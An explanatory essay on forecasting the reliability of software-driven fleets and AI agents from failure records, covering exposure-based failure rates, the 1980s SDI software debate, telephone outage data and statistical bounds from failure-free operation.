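# Forecasting the dependability of large autonomous machine systems from software failure records

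## What is forecast, and from which records

Software reliability forecasting uses the record of a program's past failures to estimate how often it will fail in future. Engineers use these estimates to decide when a program has been tested enough, and regulators see them in the safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. Forecasting is harder for large autonomous systems, which consist of many robots, driverless vehicles or AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software). These systems work with little human supervision, and often the whole fleet runs the same code.

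Suppose an operator has ten thousand delivery robots that share their software and have worked well so far. Each runs for about 2,000 hours a year. Over the past year, the operator logged forty occasions on which a robot rolled backwards without checking what was behind it, and none of them injured anyone. Forty more is a reasonable guess for next year if the software, streets and customers stay the same. But fleets usually change, because operators update the software, open in new cities and buy more robots.

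### Faults, failures and dependability

Suppose all forty events come from one mistake in the code. When a robot receives a new delivery address while reversing, the software discards the rear obstacle reading, so the robot moves for half a second without rear obstacle data. The mistake is a fault, a defect that can cause a system to fail under certain inputs or conditions. Each half-second of movement without the data is a failure, an event in which the system does not deliver the service it should.

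Much of this vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper places a third term, error, between fault and failure. An error is a wrong internal state, here the missing reading, that may or may not have an effect outside the machine. If the robot stops just as the reading disappears, there is an error but no failure. The paper also counts it as a failure when a machine does what its specification requires but the specification was inadequate. The robot's designers may never have written down that it must keep looking behind it while its address changes. The blind half-second is still a failure, and an operator who logs only departures from the specification will miss it.

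Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. It includes reliability, availability (being ready to work when needed) and safety (causing no catastrophe). A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a robot that never leaves its depot is safe but delivers no service. Avižienis and colleagues add a second definition that works as a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Applying this test requires records of severity as well as frequency. In a log that records only the number of failures, forty half-second losses of vision in empty yards would look the same as forty outside a school.

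The word "justifiably" matters too. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it goes into service. Some systems have proved extremely reliable over long use, but that does not mean anyone had good grounds to predict it. A forecast needs such grounds, and without them it is unjustified even if it later comes true.

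### Why software failures call for probability

Reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This definition applies to software even though a program's instructions do not wear out as the metal in a bearing does. Engineers call failures that come from design faults "systematic" and contrast them with "random" hardware failures, terms that can give the impression that only hardware needs statistics.

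Littlewood considers this contrast very misleading. The robot's fault is deterministic, in that exactly the same circumstances will always produce the same failure until somebody removes the fault. But nobody knows when a customer will next change an address, or whether the robot will be in reverse when that happens. This uncertainty about the inputs makes the time of the next failure uncertain. The same measures of reliability therefore apply to both kinds of failure, although the models behind them usually differ.

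How often the triggering inputs arrive depends on use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat a program's inputs as random draws in which some inputs come up more often than others. The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use, with their frequencies. Suppose the robots' profile shows that a robot spends one thousandth of its working time in reverse and receives a changed address once in 500 hours, and that the two are unrelated. A changed address then arrives while the robot is in reverse once in 500 × 1,000 = 500,000 hours on average, which gives a failure rate of 2 per million robot-hours. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of use over which one counts the failures.

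For a program that does not change and a profile that does not change, Musa and Ackerman use the simplest possible model, in which failures form a Poisson process (events that arrive independently at a steady average rate). With failure rate λ and exposure t, the expected number of failures is λt and the reliability is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

One robot working 2,000 hours a year has λt = 0.004, so it has a 99.6% chance of getting through the year without the failure. The fleet works 20 million hours in that year, so the expected number of failures is forty, about one every nine days. The fleet's chance of a year with no failures is e^(−40), which is effectively zero. The software and the failure rate are the same in both cases, so a reliability figure is ambiguous unless it is labeled as describing one robot or the fleet.

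Some systems, such as reactor protection systems, have no natural failure rate per hour because they sit idle until something goes wrong. Engineers state their reliability as a probability of failure on demand. Littlewood gives the requirement for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as one failure in a thousand demands. He cites one failure in a billion flight hours for flight control, which works continuously.

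The robot example assumes that the trigger and its frequency are known. In practice, an engineer who knew them would fix the fault instead of calculating a failure rate. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning they become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Nobody can determine the failure rate of such faults from the code, so people estimate it from the failure record.

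### Counts and rates

A failure record is a log of the failures of a system. It yields a rate only if it also states how much the system was used. Compare the delivery fleet with a smaller competitor:

- Fleet A: 40 failures in 20 million robot-hours, or 2 per million hours.
- Fleet B: 10 failures in 1 million robot-hours, or 10 per million hours.

Fleet A has four times as many failures as the other fleet but one fifth of its failure rate, because it ran for 20 times as many hours. Without the hours, Fleet A would appear less dependable. A longer list of incidents would not help, because calculating a failure rate requires the hours.

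The best-known public example is the crash data collected under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* issued by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes than another simply because it runs more vehicles over many more miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues go further in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, concluding that nobody can compute crash rates directly from the data the order requires. They all work at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which by their account was the only developer to have published both its mileage and its crash data, so the mileage reporting they recommend suits their employer.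 The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is outside the industry, has also asked the regulator to require standardized reporting of vehicle miles.

The numerator also depends on which crashes manufacturers hear about and which ones they must report. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, because it hears about more of them. In 2025, NHTSA amended its order to add a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles. A drop in reports after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that driving has become safer.

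Scanlon and colleagues take two criteria for a measure of exposure from insurance. It should be directly proportional to the expected loss, and it should be practical to obtain and verify. Hours on a charging dock do not meet the first criterion. If Fleet B counted them and so doubled its recorded hours, its calculated failure rate would halve even though no robot had become safer. Musa and Ackerman prefer execution time because software cannot fail when it is not running, and they suggest building usage meters into products so that customers can report the reading with each failure. For AI systems, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list miles, task-hours and tool calls (single requests by an agent to another program) as possible units in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They would still use incident narratives without exposure data to classify the causes of failure, but not to estimate how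 often failures happen.

### Five steps from a record to a forecast

Even a complete record that includes exposure describes only one system's past. Littlewood calls the statistical techniques "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation", and they work only if future failures arise in much the same way as the recorded ones. A forecast may have to extrapolate beyond its record in up to five ways.

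1. *To a later time.* The software, the streets and the robots stay the same and only the date changes. If the rate holds, next year brings about forty failures again. This step needs the fewest assumptions, though it does need the customers to keep changing their addresses about as often as before.

2. *To a new version.* The operator repairs the address fault and sends out an update. A clean repair removes the forty failures, but a repair can also introduce a new fault, about which the old log holds no information. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from past ones while engineers are finding and repairing faults, extrapolate the trend across successive versions. Littlewood's more conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and to count only the experience since the last repair.

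3. *To a new setting.* The robots move to a city with narrow pavements, where they spend one hundredth of their time in reverse instead of one thousandth. With no change to the code, the failure rate rises tenfold, and a fleet of the same size should expect 400 failures a year. For this reason Littlewood insists that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment and not to the product alone.

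4. *To a new kind of machine.* The operator installs the same navigation software in a driverless van. Blind half-seconds may be no more frequent than before, but a van does far more damage in one. Between vehicles and AI agents the gap is wider, because the failures themselves differ. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorized action or a privacy breach as a failure, and a log of collisions has no entries of that sort to extrapolate from.

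5. *From one machine to many.* Ten thousand robots have ten thousand times the expected failures of one robot. That multiplication gives the average but not the timing. Suppose a bridge closes and the dispatch centre sends new addresses to all ten thousand robots at once. About ten of them will be in reverse at that moment, and those ten will move blind together. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several machines from one shared cause.

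The step to a later time is extrapolation. The other steps involve transfer, which means using one system's failure record to predict the behaviour of another system, or of the same system after a change. Practical forecasts tend to combine these steps. An operator that doubles its fleet, opens in three new cities and sends out an update within a year has taken four of the five. A good record supports the forecast only to the extent that the operator can justify each step taken. Pan and colleagues similarly require any reliability claim about an AI system to have a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They consider the evidence valid only while those conditions remain materially the same.

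No single kind of evidence covers all five steps. In the 1980s dispute over missile-defence software, experts had to forecast the behaviour of a vast system before anyone had built it, using only the records of other systems. Statistical theory gives the amount of failure-free running that a given claim requires, provided that nothing changes. Researchers can check reliability growth models directly against old failure logs by hiding the later failures, making the forecast and then comparing the two. In controlled experiments, they can give several programs the same inputs and count how often they fail together, which bears on the step from one machine to many, although the programs are usually small. Field records of robots and driverless fleets come from real use, but the operator often decides what to publish. In tests of AI agents, the experimenter knows exactly how many attempts the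 agent made, but the tasks are constructed for the test. Accident investigations examine causes in the most depth and can show in detail how a good record misled the people who relied on it. Because they start from a failure, they leave out the systems with equally good records that went on working.

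## An early forecast: the missile-defence software dispute of the 1980s

In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored a network of satellites, radars and interceptors that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. By 1985, computer scientists were arguing in public about whether anyone could ever trust the network's software. The network had not been built and so had no failure record, so both sides forecast its behaviour from experience with other programs.

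### What the software had to do

The battle-management software was to run the defence with almost no human help. According to Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), it had to warn of an attack, work out where the missiles had come from and where they were going, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, control the weapons, and check whether each shot had destroyed its target. Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives the scale as thousands of missile launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. The software had to do all of this in the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive. A 1983 study for the Defense Department estimated that the software would need about 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later expected more than 40 million.

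Nobody could test such a program realistically, because that would have required a mass nuclear attack. Engineers could fire a few missiles at a test range and simulate the rest, but the simulation would depend on assumptions about the enemy's decoys, jamming and tactics, all of which the enemy could change in a real attack. The software's operational profile would come from an opponent looking for inputs it could not handle, whereas the delivery robots of the previous section get theirs from customers, who have no interest in making the software fail.

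### Parnas's argument

In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised the SDI organization on computing. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation, explaining why he thought the software would be untrustworthy. He had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including over eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. He had also consulted on defence projects for years, and he wrote that he did not object to weapons development in general.

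Parnas first observes that engineers describe most physical structures with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output. If they measure how far a beam bends under 10 tonnes and under 20, they can work out how far it will bend under 15. But a program can handle the values 10 and 20 correctly and fail at 15, because one instruction treats 15 differently. Parnas accepts that computer hardware also has a great many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Programs seldom have this repetitive structure.

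Without continuity, the only way to be sure of a program from tests alone is to test every possible input. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a report to Congress, includes an estimate by the computer scientist John Shore that this would take about 1.3 billion years for the addition program in an eight-digit calculator, at one test a second. If each number can be positive or negative, it has about 200 million possible values, which makes 4 × 10^16 pairs to test, and a year has about 32 million seconds.

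The second premise explains why so much software is nevertheless good enough to use. Parnas calls programming "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program once they find new errors rarely enough to satisfy managers, and users then find more. Military programs go through the same process. Even a minor change to aircraft software needs ground tests and then test flights in near-battle conditions, and errors still appear in combat. He describes programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to make repairs, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

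The third premise is that the missile-defence software would get no such period of use and repair. The first real attack it faced would probably be the only one, and the battle would be over before anyone could diagnose an error. Its designers would also have no similar system to learn from. Parnas had spent years applying the best available design methods to a Navy program and found that they work well only for people who have already built something similar.

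He also considered whether the system could keep working while parts of it failed. He had seen this succeed only when engineers could predict the likely failures from history, component failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He judged that missile defence met none of these conditions.

Parnas writes that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that 20 more years of research would probably not change this. He also gives a more cautious version of this conclusion, that nobody could ever believe with any confidence that the builders had succeeded. His premises support the cautious version much better, because a program might work on its first day even if nobody could show beforehand that it would. Littlewood's distinction between achieved and demonstrable reliability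 allows for this possibility.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is a generalization from professional experience. Parnas gives no failure counts or hours of use. A single very large program that had worked properly from its first day would therefore seriously weaken the argument.

### The telephone network as a counterexample

John McCarthy of Stanford University, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought he had found such a program. In a letter dated 31 July, he pointed to the telephone company AT&T's software for electronic switching, which connected calls automatically (McCarthy, 1985). By his account, it had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between nodes, compared with 6 to 10 million instructions and an estimated 4,500 interconnections for missile defence. He wrote that it had "worked well from the moment it was put into operation",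 although nobody had ever tested it in "battle". He added that mathematicians could prove parts of a program correct, and that a simulated attack could put more stress on the software than a real one.

The letter is a draft with the addressee left blank, and McCarthy's is the only name on it. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) in his computer files, dated a week later, uses "we" throughout but is unsigned, so it is not evidence that other computer scientists shared his view. It also cites the AT&T program as a success, but without the claim that it had worked from the start. The statement also says that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write. This is true, but Parnas's argument does not depend on such a principle.

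The claim about the first day matters most, but McCarthy gives no failure figures for the network's early months. The Office of Technology Assessment later contradicted the claim, saying that the long-distance telephone system had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. If so, the network is an example of Parnas's second premise. The agency also quotes a letter Parnas published in 1987, in which he dismissed statistics about error rates as a diversion. His test was whether software works acceptably when customers first use it, and he thought that it does not, even in cases much simpler than SDI.

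A third draft, also unsigned and also headed *Statement on SDI* (1985), is in a file dated December 1985. It makes a better proposal, to survey earlier large systems and find what fraction of their failures, delays and cost overruns came from program errors. It concedes that there was "no trace" of such a survey in the arguments for or against SDI. Instead, it relies on impressions from newspapers, mainly that hardware had failed far more often than software in the space programme. These impressions may have been right, but newspaper readers don't see the minor failures or the hours of operation.

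### The 1988 assessment

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its research agency for science and technology, to study whether SDI was feasible, and specifically whether anyone could meet its software requirements. Parnas sat on the advisory panel, along with engineers from defence and computer companies, but the agency took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

The agency concluded that questions about the software's dependability might never be resolvable. It saw a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of expected performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. By that definition, a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The agency put no number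 on the probability and could hardly have done so, since it found no single measure that captured software dependability and expected any estimate for missile defence to be largely subjective.

The forecast rested mostly on comparisons with large systems that people already trust. On this argument, people trust them partly because they have been in use for a long time, operate in a predictable environment and do little harm when they fail. The telephone network has all three advantages, whereas missile defence would have had none. Engineers can predict how many calls an exchange will receive at any hour, and they know which signals can arrive because they wrote the specifications for them. They can also watch new software handle real traffic, and a caller who loses a connection can dial again.

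Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s, did a much more similar job. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) describes its software, which ran to millions of lines and controlled radars, tracked incoming warheads and guided interceptors. Its computers had to handle about 10 million instructions a second at peak. Engineers tested the system with an exerciser that fed simulated echoes into the radar's receiver, so that much of the real equipment had to respond to a simulated attack. They also ran a prototype on Meck Island in the Pacific.

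Safeguard therefore shows that engineers could build and integrate a large real-time program for shooting down missiles, but it is much weaker evidence of how such a program performs in a war. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the live tests consisted of firing one or two missiles at a time towards the test site, and no enemy ever attacked the finished system. The agency added that American software experience covered only terminal defence, against warheads near the end of their flight. SDI would also have had to attack missiles as they rose and, in its later phases, track warheads and decoys through space.

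The agency considered the telephone network, Safeguard, air traffic control and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system, and concluded that all of them differed too much from a full missile defence to be adequate models. SDI officials countered that the military had deployed both Aegis and the Minuteman missile without complete system tests, and that the software problems were manageable. Frederick Brooks, a prominent software engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software.

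A year later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, raised three objections in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). One was that the agency had not evaluated any particular design, because none yet existed. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to confident predictions of success, as McCarthy concedes in unsigned drafts.

The foundation also argued that the press had misread "significant probability". It had a good case, since the Los Angeles Times editorial *Catastrophic Failure* had changed the phrase to "a very good chance", a stronger claim. The foundation's own explanation, that this was a professional statistician's usage, is not convincing either. The agency had said what it meant in ordinary words, and those words fit a probability of 10% as well as one of 60%.

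The main objection, made by the Heritage Foundation, was that critics had assumed one huge program in a central computer, whereas the Pentagon preferred many small computers working largely on their own. It said smaller programs would be simpler to write and test, and the failure of one part would not bring down the rest. An advisory group had estimated that even without any coordination, the defence would need only about 20% more weapons to make up for interceptors that chose the same target.

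The point about simplicity is somewhat persuasive, but the Office of Technology Assessment had described an initial system of hundreds of largely autonomous satellites and counted their programming among the hardest software tasks. The claim about isolated failures is weaker, because a thousand interceptors running the same program could suffer a common-cause failure, just as the delivery robots could.

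### The telephone record after 1990

In January 1990, eight months after the foundation's paper, AT&T's network failed across the United States. The network had thousands of switches, the computers that connect calls. Switches exchange information about one another's condition so that they can send calls around a breakdown, but in this case the exchange spread a local problem across the country. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the failure to interactions between systems that were trying to keep consistent information about one failed switch.

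The failure counts against the assumption that separate computers fail separately. It counts less against McCarthy's example, because a network can work well for years and still fail badly once. A failure rate can't be estimated from a single failure, and Kuhn's study comes closer to the survey that the December 1985 draft had proposed. From 1992, telephone companies had to report every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers to the Federal Communications Commission, and Kuhn classified the reports from April 1992 to March 1994 by cause. He measured each outage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the duration in minutes, so a 20-minute outage for 10,000 customers counts as 200,000.

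| Cause | Outages | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | 18 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 18% |
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 14% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% |

Over these two years the network was available more than 99.999% of the time, and software failures caused less downtime than any other cause except vandalism. Kuhn did not expect this from a network that relied so heavily on software. His result is strong evidence against any general claim that very large programs cannot be dependable.

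The 2% figure for software leaves out the AT&T failure, which happened two years before the period begins. The overload share is probably too high, and the other shares too low, because the reports count everyone served by an overloaded exchange, including people who were not trying to call. Software accounts for 9% of the downtime that remains after excluding overloads, acts of nature and errors by outsiders. Kuhn classified outages as human error when staff installed mismatched software versions, made mistakes during an upgrade or entered wrong data. Those outages account for another 7% of all downtime, more than three times the share attributed to software failures.

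Kuhn's breakdown of the 44 software failures is also relevant to the 1990 event. Thirty-one happened in recovery mode, while the software was dealing with another problem. About half the code in a telephone switch detects and corrects errors. Kuhn judges that this code works very well overall, although most of the recorded software failures occurred in it.

He gives several reasons for the network's reliability. Switch manufacturers used some of the best development methods in the industry. The network is also "loosely coupled", a term he takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. It can send a call by many routes, and a short delay does little harm. Operators also watched the switches around the clock and could usually change the software while it was running, sometimes from thousands of miles away. They fixed many failures in under an hour, and a restart was often enough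 to restore service temporarily.

Good development methods could carry over to missile defence, but the other advantages mostly could not. The average software outage in Kuhn's data lasted 119 minutes, which he regards as short, but a missile would land in about half an hour. Telephone companies tolerate overloads because enough capacity for the busiest day would cost too much, whereas an attacker who launches hundreds of thousands of decoys is trying to cause an overload. An availability of 99.999%, averaged over two mostly ordinary years, gives little indication of how a system would perform in its worst half-hour.

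### Choosing a comparison system

McCarthy chose the telephone network mainly for its size. Lines of code and interconnections are easy to compare, and a larger program gives programmers more opportunities for error. But the network was dependable in the 1990s largely for reasons unrelated to size: it had carried real traffic for years, and it had spare routes, staff who could intervene, and customers who could wait. A forecaster who uses its record to predict the dependability of another system has to show that the other system shares these features or can do without them.

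In the 1980s, no system both did a similar job and had a useful record. The telephone network had been in use for decades, but it did a different job under much easier conditions. Safeguard did a similar job, but its record consisted of tests. More data on either would not have solved this, because the missing information was about behaviour under attack. The agency's vague "significant probability" was probably about as precise as the evidence allowed.

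The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right. Even a war would have tested the system only once, and a single failure is compatible with a failure probability of 10% or of 60%.

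## What failure-free operation can prove

Suppose a system has never failed, nobody has changed it, and it will keep receiving the same mix of inputs. A forecast then has to extrapolate only to a later time. Even so, the failure-free record rules out only failure rates above a certain level, which depends on the length of the record.

### The bound from zero failures

In the Poisson model, a system with failure rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of getting through an exposure T without failing. A high rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. To find out how high, an engineer calculates the rate at which a clean run of this length would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

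e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

If a system runs for time T without failing, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 3/T, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been below 5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln 100, or about 4.6.

Suppose the ten thousand delivery robots finish a year, or 20 million robot-hours, without injuring anyone. The upper bound on the injury rate is 3/20,000,000, or 0.15 per million robot-hours. At that rate, the robots would cause three injuries on average over another 20 million hours. After one failure-free year, a fleet of any size could still average up to three failures a year.

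The 95% confidence level means that an engineer who always uses this rule will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular fleet's failure rate lies below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineer believed beforehand.

For the most critical systems, the required bound is far too low to prove in practice. To show that flight-control software fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is some 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a fleet of ten thousand running day and night on the same software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the requirement is so strict. Even at that failure rate, a thousand aircraft with a 30-year life would have about a 10% chance of at least one such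 failure, a figure consistent with roughly ten hours of flying a day. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

### An even chance of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a system that has never failed is likely to keep going. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior (a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates) and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer with almost no prior knowledge, they choose a flat prior that gives equal weight to every rate from zero upwards:

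p(λ) = 1

They multiply this by e^(−λT), the probability of the clean run, and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. This gives the observer's revised belief:

p(λ | no failures in T) = T e^(−λT)

At a known rate λ, the system would survive a further time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging that over the revised belief gives

R(t) = T/(T + t).

A system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require observing a billion such hours first. A 90% chance of one more year without failure requires nine years without failure already.

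The revised belief also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/T. With this prior, the Bayesian bound and the confidence bound are therefore equal, although they mean different things.

The flat prior doesn't describe anyone's real beliefs, because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as just as likely as a rate between zero and one, and its total weight is infinite. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is "rather unrealistic", but they chose it because another common way of expressing ignorance, a prior proportional to 1/λ, gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. Engineers still use a similar prior for systems that act on demand. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, a sensor that detects an obstacle in all 1,000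 trials on a test track has an estimated failure probability of 1/1,002.

A more realistic prior could give a better forecast, so Littlewood and Strigini work out how favourable it would have to be. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer wants to claim an even chance that it will last a million more. In one of their solutions, the observer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises this only to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

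The developer's past successes don't provide enough support for such a belief. If ten earlier projects all met the requirement, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the same kind of calculation gives the next project only an 11/12 chance of meeting it. Few developers have even ten comparable successes. Stronger priors can shorten the period of failure-free operation needed, but only if the assessor can defend them.

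### Testing, debugging and redundancy

Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by using evidence from debugging and redundant designs. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that neither works. Their example is an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as one failure per billion hours.

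If a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, engineers testing ten thousand copies would wait an expected 114 years for the first failure. To tell this system reliably from one that fails ten times as often, they would need about three failures, which would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

Running the tests faster than real time helps some systems. If a program receives one input a day in service and engineers can run ten tests a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But flight-control software already receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little room to speed up its tests. Engineers must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

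Butler and Finelli also fit a simple reliability growth model to a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running at normal speed. For the other five programs in the same experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures rest on the favorable assumption that the trend holds far beyond the data.

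Redundancy may make a very low failure rate easier to establish. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows whichever answer at least two versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Assuming independence, engineers might need to show only that each version meets the one-in-a-million rate, which takes far less testing.

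The result holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the same three versions could have anywhere from zero to about a 1% chance of failure per hour, so engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail on the same input. In a system that meets its requirement, these joint failures occur no more often than the requirement allows, so measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

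A long test can even be misleading. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from such a result that the versions fail independently would estimate about three joint failures in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is more than 300 times higher. Experiments have found dependence between versions of less reliable programs, but no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the level of reliability aircraft need.

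Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either lower their requirements or keep them and give up measuring whether systems meet them. They also predict that, without a major change in methods, major disasters are "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". This doesn't follow from their calculations, which show a limit on how much reliability engineers can demonstrate, not on how much they can achieve. Seven years later, Littlewood wrote that the service records of recent airliners had vindicated the safety claims made before the aircraft flew. He also cited the Ariane 5 rocket disaster as a case in which equally competent engineers had been wrong.

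### Driverless cars and the human death rate

Human drivers set a lower standard than flight control does. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe. They use a formula for separate trials, treating each mile as one trial:

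n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

C is the confidence level and R is the probability of completing a mile without a death. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. The 3/T rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the 3/T rule, that record excluded only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. It therefore gave almost no evidence about whether the cars were safer than human drivers, though they may well have been.

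Driving 275 million miles is also enough only if nobody dies. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, because the engineer must then find the death rate at which there would be a 5% chance of at most one death. Kalra and Paddock also consider more useful claims, which require many more miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

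These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen by more than a third by 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. A study lasting decades could therefore show only that driverless cars match the human death rate from when the study began.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that autonomous cars are safe enough before they go on sale. This conclusion depends on their assumptions, and the fleet of 100 cars is the easiest to change. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, accepts the calculation but asks why there should be only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 275 million miles would take just over five months and 8.8 billion miles would take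 14 years. Waymo now runs a much larger fleet than the one in the RAND calculation. But driving 100,000 cars on public roads is no longer a test before release, and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### Modest rates are worth demonstrating

None of this makes failure-free testing useless. The required exposure falls in proportion to the strictness of the claim, and many useful claims are within reach:

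| Claim | Failure-free exposure, 95% confidence | Failure-free exposure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 46,000 hours |
| At most 1 failure in a million demands | 3 million demands | 4.6 million demands |
| At most 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 422 million miles |
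| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The requirement for Sizewell B's protection software was originally one failure in 10,000 demands, but it was relaxed to one in 1,000. Littlewood reports that the experts who assessed the software thought the evidence supported only the weaker figure, and a review of the plant's wider safety case found this good enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the scale that the stricter claim requires. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Britain's nuclear guidelines never allowed designers to assume a software failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection.

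Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, explains how even a rough estimate of software reliability can improve a design. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, so an accident occurs only if both fail. The mechanical part fails once in 100 times. A third component can cause an accident by itself, with a probability of one in 100,000. If engineers assume that the software almost never fails, they will spend their effort on the third component. But if they can justify claiming no better than one failure in 100 for the software, the program and its backup would fail together once in 10,000 times. The pair would then be ten times as likely as the third component to cause an accident, so engineers should work on the pair first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to make the right choice.

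Ashmore's team at Britain's defence research laboratory ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core, including the check on each answer. At that speed, a 32-core computer needs about eight minutes for the 4.6 million tests in the table. Some programs are small enough to test completely. A program whose inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million input combinations, which the same computer could test in under four hours. Parnas's argument that nobody can test every input holds for large programs, but not for many small controllers.

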